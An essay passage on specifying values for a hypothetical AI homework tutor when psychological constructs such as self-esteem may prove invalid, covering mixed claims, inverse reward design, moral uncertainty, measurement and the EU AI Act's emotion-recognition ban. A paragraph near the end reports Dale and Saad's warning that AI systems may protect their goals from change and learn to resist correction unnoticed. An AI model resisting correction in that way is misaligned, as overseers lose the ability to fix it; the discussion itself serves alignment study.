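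Suppose a mother tells the tutor that she wants her daughter to have high self-esteem. She thinks of it as an inner strength that will keep the girl happy, hard-working and away from drugs. Reports of a confident child will please her, so the tutor may learn to produce them. If it looks for the inner strength instead, it may find nothing that has all those effects.

Self-esteem differs from a ghost, though, because there is a real pattern behind the answers to Rosenberg's questions. People who call themselves failures today will probably do so again next month. Wentworth's example of a variable that corresponds to something real is a tree, which even an alien could recognize as a repeating pattern because examining one tree gives information about others. But the pattern behind the answers may consist largely of a gloomy outlook, which the mother wouldn't have called self-esteem. So predictive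 power is evidence that the tutor has found something real, but not that it has found what the mother cares about.

The tutor could ask the mother why she wants her daughter to have self-esteem. If she wants to keep her daughter off drugs, the tutor should tell her that praise probably won't help much. If she can't bear to hear her daughter call herself stupid, that reason still holds even though the vaccine theory failed. Many people probably have both reasons and have never had to separate them.

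### Mixed claims

Data alone cannot settle all this, even if the system drops any target that research shows to be useless, because some of the claims that researchers test already contain value judgements. Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation mixed if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement, whether moral, political, aesthetic or about what is good for a person. For example, "long commutes lower well-being" is a mixed claim, because somebody has to decide what well-being is before anyone can measure it.

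The claim that scores on Rosenberg's scale predict marks is hardly mixed, and data can more or less settle it. The claim that self-esteem improves pupils' well-being is mixed. Most claims about self-esteem as Branden or the California task force defined it are also mixed, because their definitions include integrity or responsibility.

A definition can decide the result in advance. Suppose a developer measures well-being as the average of five scores, one of which is a score for self-worth. If the tutor raises self-worth by one point and changes nothing else, well-being goes up by 0.2. No study using this measure could find that self-worth contributes nothing to well-being, because self-worth is part of the measure. A definition can also rule out well-being in advance. Alexandrova points out that researchers who equate well-being with happy feelings can't count a tortured artist as doing well,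 however wholeheartedly she endorses her life.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted science to be ethically neutral. One way to achieve this would be to restate mixed claims as conditionals, such as "if well-being is satisfaction with life, then self-esteem increases it". Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which definitions of well-being to test. Philosophers and religions have proposed far more definitions, such as knowledge of God, than anyone could test, and any choice among them is a value judgement.

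Facts often give people good reason to change their values, so scientists cannot leave the value judgements to philosophers. Developmental psychologists think secure attachment is crucial to children's well-being partly because they know what happens to children who grow up in institutions. Similarly, learning that some people with high self-esteem are bullies is a good reason to stop treating a high opinion of oneself as good in itself. Data can therefore help settle a value target, but only together with judgements about what matters.

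Alexandrova warns against imposition, which is building into research a view of well-being that the people studied have good reason to reject, and inattention, which is failing to notice that one has made a value judgement. A developer who programs the tutor to drop any target that doesn't raise "measured well-being" risks both. Which targets survive depends on the measure chosen, even though the procedure looks neutral. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Later work that Kahneman co-wrote qualified the finding, but a system that had relied on it in 2010 would have kept income as a target if it measured life evaluation and dropped it if it measured emotional well-being.

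### Aiming at what is good for people

Some people conclude that designers should tell an AI to aim at what is good for people, whatever that turns out to be, rather than give it a fixed list of qualities to promote. Defenders of natural law ethics, for example, hold that human beings need health, friendship and knowledge because of the kind of creature they are. On this view, people discover what is good for them and can be wrong about it, much as they can be wrong about physics.

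Dale and Saad call this sort of target an indirect normative target. The designer specifies a standard, such as whatever values the evidence best supports, and the AI works out what meets it. Under such a target, self-esteem would have been only a current best guess, which the AI could drop without any change to its instructions.

The objection is that somebody still has to say what is good for people. Dale and Saad acknowledge that many ethical ideas are hard to formalize and measure. Preferences are easier to measure, but that doesn't make them the right target. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Leaving the question to the AI is also risky, because even if developers managed to build artificial moral agents, nothing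 guarantees that those agents would share human values (*Acceptable Misalignment*, 2026).

California's task force also wanted what was good for people, and it sincerely believed that this meant self-esteem. An instruction to do what is good for people would have allowed every programme the task force recommended. This broader goal would have given the members a reason to change course when the evidence was weaker than they had hoped, but only if they were willing to accept that evidence.

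Even an AI with all the evidence would face questions that evidence alone can't answer. Suppose a girl is content with a mark of 50 and would rather spend her evenings playing football. Research can estimate what another hour of algebra would do for her marks, and perhaps for her income at 30, but not how much those are worth compared with the football, or whether she, her parents or her school should decide. If the developer tells an AI tutor only to do what is good for her, the tutor will have to answer those questions as well.

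## Ways to specify values when the psychology may be wrong

A developer who doesn't want to leave such questions to the tutor has to give it a more definite target, which usually depends on more psychological claims. Researchers have suggested several ways to limit the damage if those claims are wrong, but they have tried few of them on deployed AI systems.

### Testing linchpin findings first

The most direct protection is to test a theory before building on it. Sarma and colleagues proposed replicating linchpin findings. They had in mind an AI that starts out uncertain about human values and learns about them by observing people's choices. Such an AI needs initial assumptions about what people value, and the more accurate these are, the fewer examples it needs and the less harm it is likely to do while it learns.

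Sarma and colleagues wanted researchers to nominate important studies on a wiki and debate the nominations until they agreed. One way to reach agreement is the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately over several rounds and see summaries of one another's answers. Teams would then repeat the chosen studies, ideally after registering their methods. For disputes too broad for a replication to settle, Sarma and colleagues suggested workshops and special issues of journals. Their paper is a short proposal and reports no replications.

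For the AI tutor, the claim to test is that raising pupils' self-esteem raises their marks. The developer could easily make the mistake of testing whether self-esteem predicts later marks. That finding would very probably replicate, since researchers using the cross-lagged panel model find such effects between most pairs of related qualities, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the tutor's praise does any good.

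The main objection to testing first is that a trial able to isolate the effect of self-esteem would need nearly 13,000 pupils and at least two years. A tutor depends on many psychological claims, so the developer can't test them all and should start with those that would change the tutor's behavior most if they proved false.

### Emotion recognition and the EU's AI Act

Sarma and colleagues suggested theories of emotion as a place to start. On one view, emotions come from innate programs that evolution has preserved, while on another, people mostly construct them through social inference. An AI that reads feelings from faces relies on something close to the first view, because a scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people usually scowl and other people usually don't.

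The best-known support for the first view comes from Papua New Guinea, where researchers asked members of a preliterate group to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review of this research, Americans identified the expressions with high accuracy, and many psychologists concluded that six basic emotions have universal facial signals.

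Later evidence is less favourable. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected expression had a correlation of only .31 with measures of the emotion, and people who felt an emotion showed the expected expression about 22 per cent of the time. Defenders of basic emotions reply that people hide their feelings, follow local rules about what to show, and differ in their facial muscles.

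But *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, a large study of people in six countries, found 28 dimensions of facial expression whose meanings were 63 per cent the same across the countries. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, because people can agree on what a scowl means even if they seldom scowl when angry. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that researchers have often confused three questions: which expressions people produce, how accurately others infer feelings from them, and how others react to an expression whatever the person feels. Research has traditionally used posed faces, which are poorly suited to showing what people do when they really feel something.

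The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, even though psychologists still disagree about the underlying science. *Recital 44*, on the European Commission's website, justifies the ban by citing both the imbalance of power at work and at school, and "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission would begin enforcing the Act's prohibitions on that date.

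The ban is narrower than the doubts about the science. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) limit it to inferences from biometric data, which include faces, voices and typing rhythm but not the content of what someone writes. A school therefore may not use a tutor that infers frustration from a pupil's typing rhythm, but this ban doesn't stop it from using one that infers frustration from what she writes in her answers. The guidelines also allow a language-learning app to infer emotions when people use it on their own, but not when an educational institution requires them to use it. General monitoring of well-being doesn't qualify for the medical exception. The tutor's monthly questionnaire uses no biometric data, so this ban doesn't cover it.

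According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* (2026), emotion recognition that isn't banned counts as high-risk, and the main reason for the ban was the imbalance of power. The Forum adds that the rules don't distinguish emotion from mood, so it is unclear whether they cover mood detection. The law is meant to protect people from doubtful psychology, but it also depends on a psychological term that is hard to define.

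A value target is safer if the reasons for it don't all depend on the same finding. The ban on emotion recognition in schools has this advantage. One reason for it is that pupils have little power to refuse, and that would still be true if engineers learned to read emotions accurately.

### Treating the stated target as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes another method, in which the system treats the reward it receives as evidence of what its designer wanted rather than as the definition of it.

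In their example, Alice writes a reward that tells a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava. A better robot would reason that Alice would have written the same reward whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, since her view of lava made no difference in her tests. It couldn't tell which was true, so it would go around the lava.

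The method gives each possible goal a probability:

P(goal, given the stated reward) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × V) / Z.

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. V is how well the behaviour produced by the stated reward would score under that goal in the setting the designer had in mind. β is how skilled the designer is at choosing rewards. Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the rewards the designer could have chosen, so a goal doesn't become more likely just because it rates all behaviour highly.

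Suppose the tutor's developer could have rewarded either self-esteem or finished homework. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the three goals in the table seemed equally likely at first. The tutor estimates how well each reward would have worked in ordinary classrooms.

| Possible real goal | Value of rewarding self-esteem | Value of rewarding finished homework | Chance of choosing the self-esteem reward | Probability of the goal afterwards |
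|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 3 | 1 | 88% | 47% |
| Self-esteem | 3 | 1 | 88% | 47% |
| Finished homework | 1 | 3 | 12% | 6% |

The developer's choice makes finished homework an unlikely goal, but it can't distinguish skill from self-esteem, because the two rose together in the classrooms.

The tutor then has to act without knowing which goal is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot choose the plan with the best worst-case result. In the earlier example of a ten-hour week, *t* hours of teaching and 10 − *t* hours of praise raise skill by 2*t* and self-esteem by 20 − *t*. The lower of the two gains is largest when they are equal, so a tutor following the robot's rule would teach for 6 hours 40 minutes. This is much better than spending all ten hours on praise, as a tutor that took its reward literally would, but a developer who wanted only skill would still lose a third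 of the lessons.

The answer also depends on the baseline the tutor uses. If an ordinary week has eight hours of teaching and two of praise, the tutor could count only gains and losses relative to that week. The cautious choice is then to leave the week as it is, because any change makes things worse by one standard or the other. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they used behaviour in the training setting as the baseline.

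The tests used simulated grids in which 5 per cent of the squares were lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no sensor for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted every square into one of the three terrains Alice knew about. The literal robots could then mistake lava for the target, and the robots using the method had more trouble working out which goals fitted the stated reward and how uncertain to be about them.

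A cautious robot that avoids unfamiliar things also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method can't identify the real goal, or anything near it, unless that goal is among the candidate goals. It also assumes that designers don't make systematic mistakes.

The main obstacle to using the method for self-esteem is that last assumption, that the stated reward works fairly well in the setting where the designer chose it. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the assumption. The method corrects for what a designer forgot to consider, but not for a false theory, which may lead a developer to choose a reward that fails even in the original setting. Suppose the tutor could praise pupils freely in the trial classrooms, and the self-esteem reward produced hours of praise and little learning. Working backwards from that result, the tutor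 would infer that the developer probably wanted pupils to feel good and cared little about algebra.

Asking the designer for more than one reward can help. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a single goal that could explain all of them. They studied people doing this for grid worlds and a robot arm. A tutor's developer could write one reward for a pupil who has just failed, another for a confident pupil and a third for the week before an exam. If the developer leaves self-esteem out of the exam-week reward, that suggests marks mattered more to them all along.

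### Weighing rival theories

A developer who can't find out which theory is true can still estimate how likely each one is and what each would imply. Suppose a praise-first lesson improves a pupil's marks by 10 points a year if self-esteem drives learning, and lowers them by 4 if it doesn't because it takes time from teaching. A teaching-first lesson adds 5 points either way. If *p* is the probability that self-esteem drives learning, the praise-first lesson has an expected gain of

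10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 4.

This is more than 5 only when *p* is above 9/14, or about 64 per cent, so it isn't enough for the self-esteem theory to be more likely than not.

The developer can also work out how much a decisive test of the theory would be worth. After such a test, the tutor would use the right lesson in either case, gaining 10 points if the theory was true and 5 if it wasn't.

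| Probability that self-esteem drives learning | Praise first | Teaching first | Decisive test, then the better lesson | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 5 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 5.8 | 5 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 8.6 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.9 |

For a developer who is 70 per cent confident in the theory, a decisive test raises the expected gain from 5.8 to 8.5 points. The test is worth most at about 64 per cent confidence, where the developer has no reason to prefer one lesson over the other. If the test is right only 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the theory is true, the developer who is 70 per cent confident can expect 7.3 points by following it. That makes it worth about 1.5 points, a little more than half as much as a decisive test.

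The probability is the weakest part of this calculation. Judging by the replication records of popular psychological theories, the developer should start between 25 and 50 per cent, which favours teaching first. An enthusiast might start at 90 per cent and see little value in a test. But the calculation at least shows how confident a person must be to justify the praise-first lesson. A developer who chooses that lesson at 60 per cent is making a mistake by their own standards.

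Dale and Saad discuss a rival rule called My Favorite Theory, under which people who are uncertain about morality follow whichever moral theory they find most credible. If the developer treated psychological theories the same way, the tutor would put praise first once the developer was 51 per cent confident in the theory that favours it, even if praise lowered marks by 40 points when the theory was false. Weighing the stakes avoids this, but it needs a common unit. Marks provide one here, but there is no obvious unit if one theory implies that schools should improve marks and another implies that they should above all keep pupils from despising themselves. In that case the developer would have to decide how many marks a given reduction in self-contempt is worth, and psychology can't determine that number.

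### Combining several constructs

A developer could also spread the risk by measuring several qualities, such as self-esteem, optimism, self-compassion and a sense of competence. If one turned out to be worthless, the developer could still use the others.

This works well when the measures make different mistakes. Suppose there are five questionnaires, each of which misjudges how a pupil is doing by a typical 10 points. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the five is off by only 10/√5, or 4.5 points. If the errors correlate .60 with one another, the average is off by

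10 × √(1/5 + 4/5 × .60) = 8.2.

Even a hundred such questionnaires would still be off by 7.8. Errors like these are likely here, because an optimistic pupil will score high on all four qualities. Research on emotion had a similar problem, since many studies could agree with one another while relying on posed faces. Combining the scores with a geometric mean doesn't help when the same bias raises them all.

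Developers do better to combine measures that would fail for different reasons, such as a pupil's questionnaire, her teacher's report, the difficulty of the problems she chooses and her marks on problems she solves alone. If only her questionnaire score improves, the developer should suspect the questionnaire.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a case of this. Their robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. Later it met squares that one sensor identified as the target and the other as grass. A robot that took its reward literally might head for those squares, but the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognized. Likewise, the tutor could wait to change its methods until different measures agree. But different kinds of measures often disagree even when none is broken. For example, students' ratings of their own social skills matched their roommates' ratings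 poorly, and a tutor that waited for such measures to agree might never change its methods.

### Reasons in ordinary language

The developer could tell the tutor what to do and why in ordinary words, without using psychological constructs. The instruction might read: "Point out what a pupil did right as well as what she got wrong. We think this helps pupils keep trying, though the evidence is mixed. Never mock a mistake, because every pupil deserves respect." If research showed that encouragement doesn't help pupils keep trying, the tutor or its developer could see that only the first rule was in doubt. Claude's constitution explains many of its instructions in a similar way.

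Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that plain text is too loose to guide an AI reliably. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to be helpful could give the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts, depending on how it interprets "helpful". When something goes wrong, developers can't easily tell which word the system misread. Adding "but be safe" may make it refuse to give any medical advice.

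This criticism applies more to slogans than to instructions with reasons. An AI that knows it should be helpful *so that students learn* has a good basis for refusing to hand over exam answers. But Edelman and colleagues are right that nobody can prove how a model will apply a reason to a new case.

They don't want to go back to users' preferences either, because one can't tell from a preference whether it comes from a person's values, an addiction or social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which are structured enough to separate a person's values from passing wants and to record how the values support one another. They also want to align institutions along with AI systems, since institutions can distort what people care about. In their example, a user's wish for real connection becomes a platform's count of daily users, and then a company's quarterly revenue. Similarly, the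 tutor could turn a mother's wish that her daughter not feel stupid into a questionnaire total, which the developer could then turn into a sales figure.

In moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" said on reflection that they cared whether she could talk to mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser in that situation by moving from one value to another. These judgements form a graph, and an algorithm uses it to identify the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result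 were fair, even if their own value had not won.

This could help with self-esteem because the method defines values as criteria for choice that are "not merely instrumental". A father who wants his son to have self-esteem only to improve the boy's marks would have to name a different value, perhaps that his son can hear criticism without giving up. His answer would no longer depend on the claim that self-esteem improves schoolwork.

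The tutor would still need psychology to work out how to help the boy take criticism. People also can't always tell which of their values are instrumental. In 1990 many Californian parents might have sincerely called self-esteem part of a good life, partly because they had heard that it kept many lives from going badly. Finding a process fair isn't evidence that it gives good advice, and the model conducting the interviews may steer people towards particular answers. Edelman and colleagues call thick models of value "still mostly theoretical".

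With a school tutor, it is also unclear who should be asked. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish between a user authorizing an AI to hold them to their own higher goals and someone else imposing goals on them. An adult learning Spanish can authorize an app to nag her, but a ten-year-old can't do so in quite the same way, and her parents and school may want different things.

### Recording what each target depends on

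Whichever method a developer uses, it helps to write down what each part of the system assumes and what evidence would change it. For the tutor, such a record might begin like this:

| Claim | What depends on it | Evidence against it | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising self-esteem improves marks | The reward for higher questionnaire totals | A large trial rules out a useful gain | Remove the reward |
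| The questionnaire measures these pupils' self-esteem | The monthly adjustments | Totals rise, but teachers see no difference | Stop adjusting, and check the scale |
| Accurate encouragement makes pupils more willing to try | The wording of feedback | Pupils choose easier problems after it | Reword it, and test again |
| Every pupil deserves respect | The rule against mockery | No study of marks could refute it | Nothing |

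The record also makes it harder for a developer to switch reasons without noticing. If the self-esteem reward was meant to improve marks, and marks don't improve, someone who wants to keep it to prevent depression has to add a new row and say what would count against the new reason. The recorded reasons would also make it easier to resolve the ontological crisis that might follow if a new model inside the tutor represented "self-esteem" differently.

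"Rules out a useful gain" needs a number, and the developer should choose it before seeing the results, as researchers do when they preregister a study. Suppose the smallest useful gain is .05 of a standard deviation in marks, the effect that the 13,000-pupil trial would be designed to detect. With about 3,200 pupils in each group, that trial has a margin of error of about .035. The rule could be:

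- **An estimate below .015.** The confidence interval excludes .05, so remove the reward.
- **An estimate above .035.** The interval excludes zero, so keep the reward.
- **Anything in between.** Collect more data, and don't increase the reward meanwhile.

If self-esteem has no effect on marks, a trial this large will lead the developer to remove the reward about four times in five.

These methods only help if people can still change the system. Dale and Saad want AI systems to respond to arguments that undermine their values, but to err on the side of changing too little and to remain correctable by human overseers. For several common ways of training AI, they think the best option may be to add a rule that the system must get a human's approval before any high-stakes action. They warn that this may be difficult with very capable systems, because most goals give a system a reason to protect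 those goals from change, and punishing visible resistance could teach it to resist in ways that nobody notices. With a homework tutor, the company that sells it is more likely to resist changes than the tutor is, especially if the company advertises that the tutor makes children confident.

Dale and Saad also propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. For the tutor, one model might reason like Orth and Robins, another like Baumeister and a third like Branden. If they disagreed about a change, the tutor would stay as it was. The proposal assumes that inaction is safer than action, which Dale and Saad acknowledge isn't true in combat or on a motorway. It may not be true for the tutor either, because if the tutor already spends hours on useless praise, a divided parliament would let that continue. Models built from similar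 training data may also share popular beliefs about self-esteem, even if their designers instruct them to argue differently.

### How far people have tested these methods

Most of the evidence comes from small or artificial settings. Inverse reward design worked in simulated grids. Moral graph elicitation produced a result that people considered fair, but using that result to choose a chatbot's replies is a separate step. Companies use written instructions with reasons to train models that hundreds of millions of people talk to. They test whether the models follow the instructions, but passing those tests doesn't show that users are better off. The EU's limits on emotion inference are law, though rules for certain high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, according to Xinhua. The linchpin project for AI, the AI parliament and the tutor's record of claims are only proposals. Psychologists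 have shown that large replication projects are feasible, but not that AI developers would change their products because of one.

### When to revise, and who decides

If encouragement does help, pupils who go without it for two years while a developer waits for better evidence lose the benefit. But the developer can use the best current guess while testing it. Suppose confidence in that guess is 70 per cent, the tutor will be in use for five years, and a decisive trial takes the first two. During the trial, half the pupils get praise-first lessons and half get teaching-first ones, so the average expected gain is 5.4 points a year rather than 5.8. Apart from its expenses, the trial lowers the expected gain by 0.8 points per pupil over those two years, then raises it by 2.7 points a year for the remaining three, or 8.1 in total. If the company replaces the tutor after two years, the results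 come too late for that version but should still be useful for the next, because they are about pupils rather than software.

Revising too quickly can also be a mistake. A developer who followed the latest large review would have dropped self-esteem in 2003 and restored it in 2022. But both reviews cited the same effect size for schoolwork, .08, so a rule based on effect size would have changed the tutor less often than one based on reviewers' conclusions.

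Changing the tutor is also disruptive, since teachers have to adapt and pupils notice when it suddenly stops being encouraging. If the disruption from each switch between lessons is equivalent to a loss of one point, a tutor that puts praise first should change only when the probability falls below 57 per cent, and one that puts teaching first should change only when it rises above 71 per cent. The range between those figures, in which the developer should leave the tutor as it is, narrows if the new lesson will stay in use for years, because the disruption is then spread over a longer time.

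Dale and Saad's advice to change too little rather than too much makes the most sense for very powerful systems, where a wrong change of values could be catastrophic and impossible to reverse. An AI homework tutor can change back next term, so it should be quick to drop practices that may be hurting pupils, such as inflated praise. It can be slower to drop those that take little effort and are probably harmless.

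Someone still has to decide when a theory has failed. Researchers could do this, but the 2003 and 2022 reviews covered much of the same literature and would support different answers. The company has the most data but also the most to lose from an unfavourable result. An outside panel with nothing to sell could estimate the effect and its uncertainty, perhaps by the Delphi method.

The panel couldn't determine from its expertise whether .05 of a standard deviation is worth three hours of algebra, or whether a small risk of making some children conceited is acceptable. The schools and parents who use the tutor should decide these questions. If a government required every school to use it, elected representatives should decide, though in California in 1986 they were the ones promoting self-esteem.
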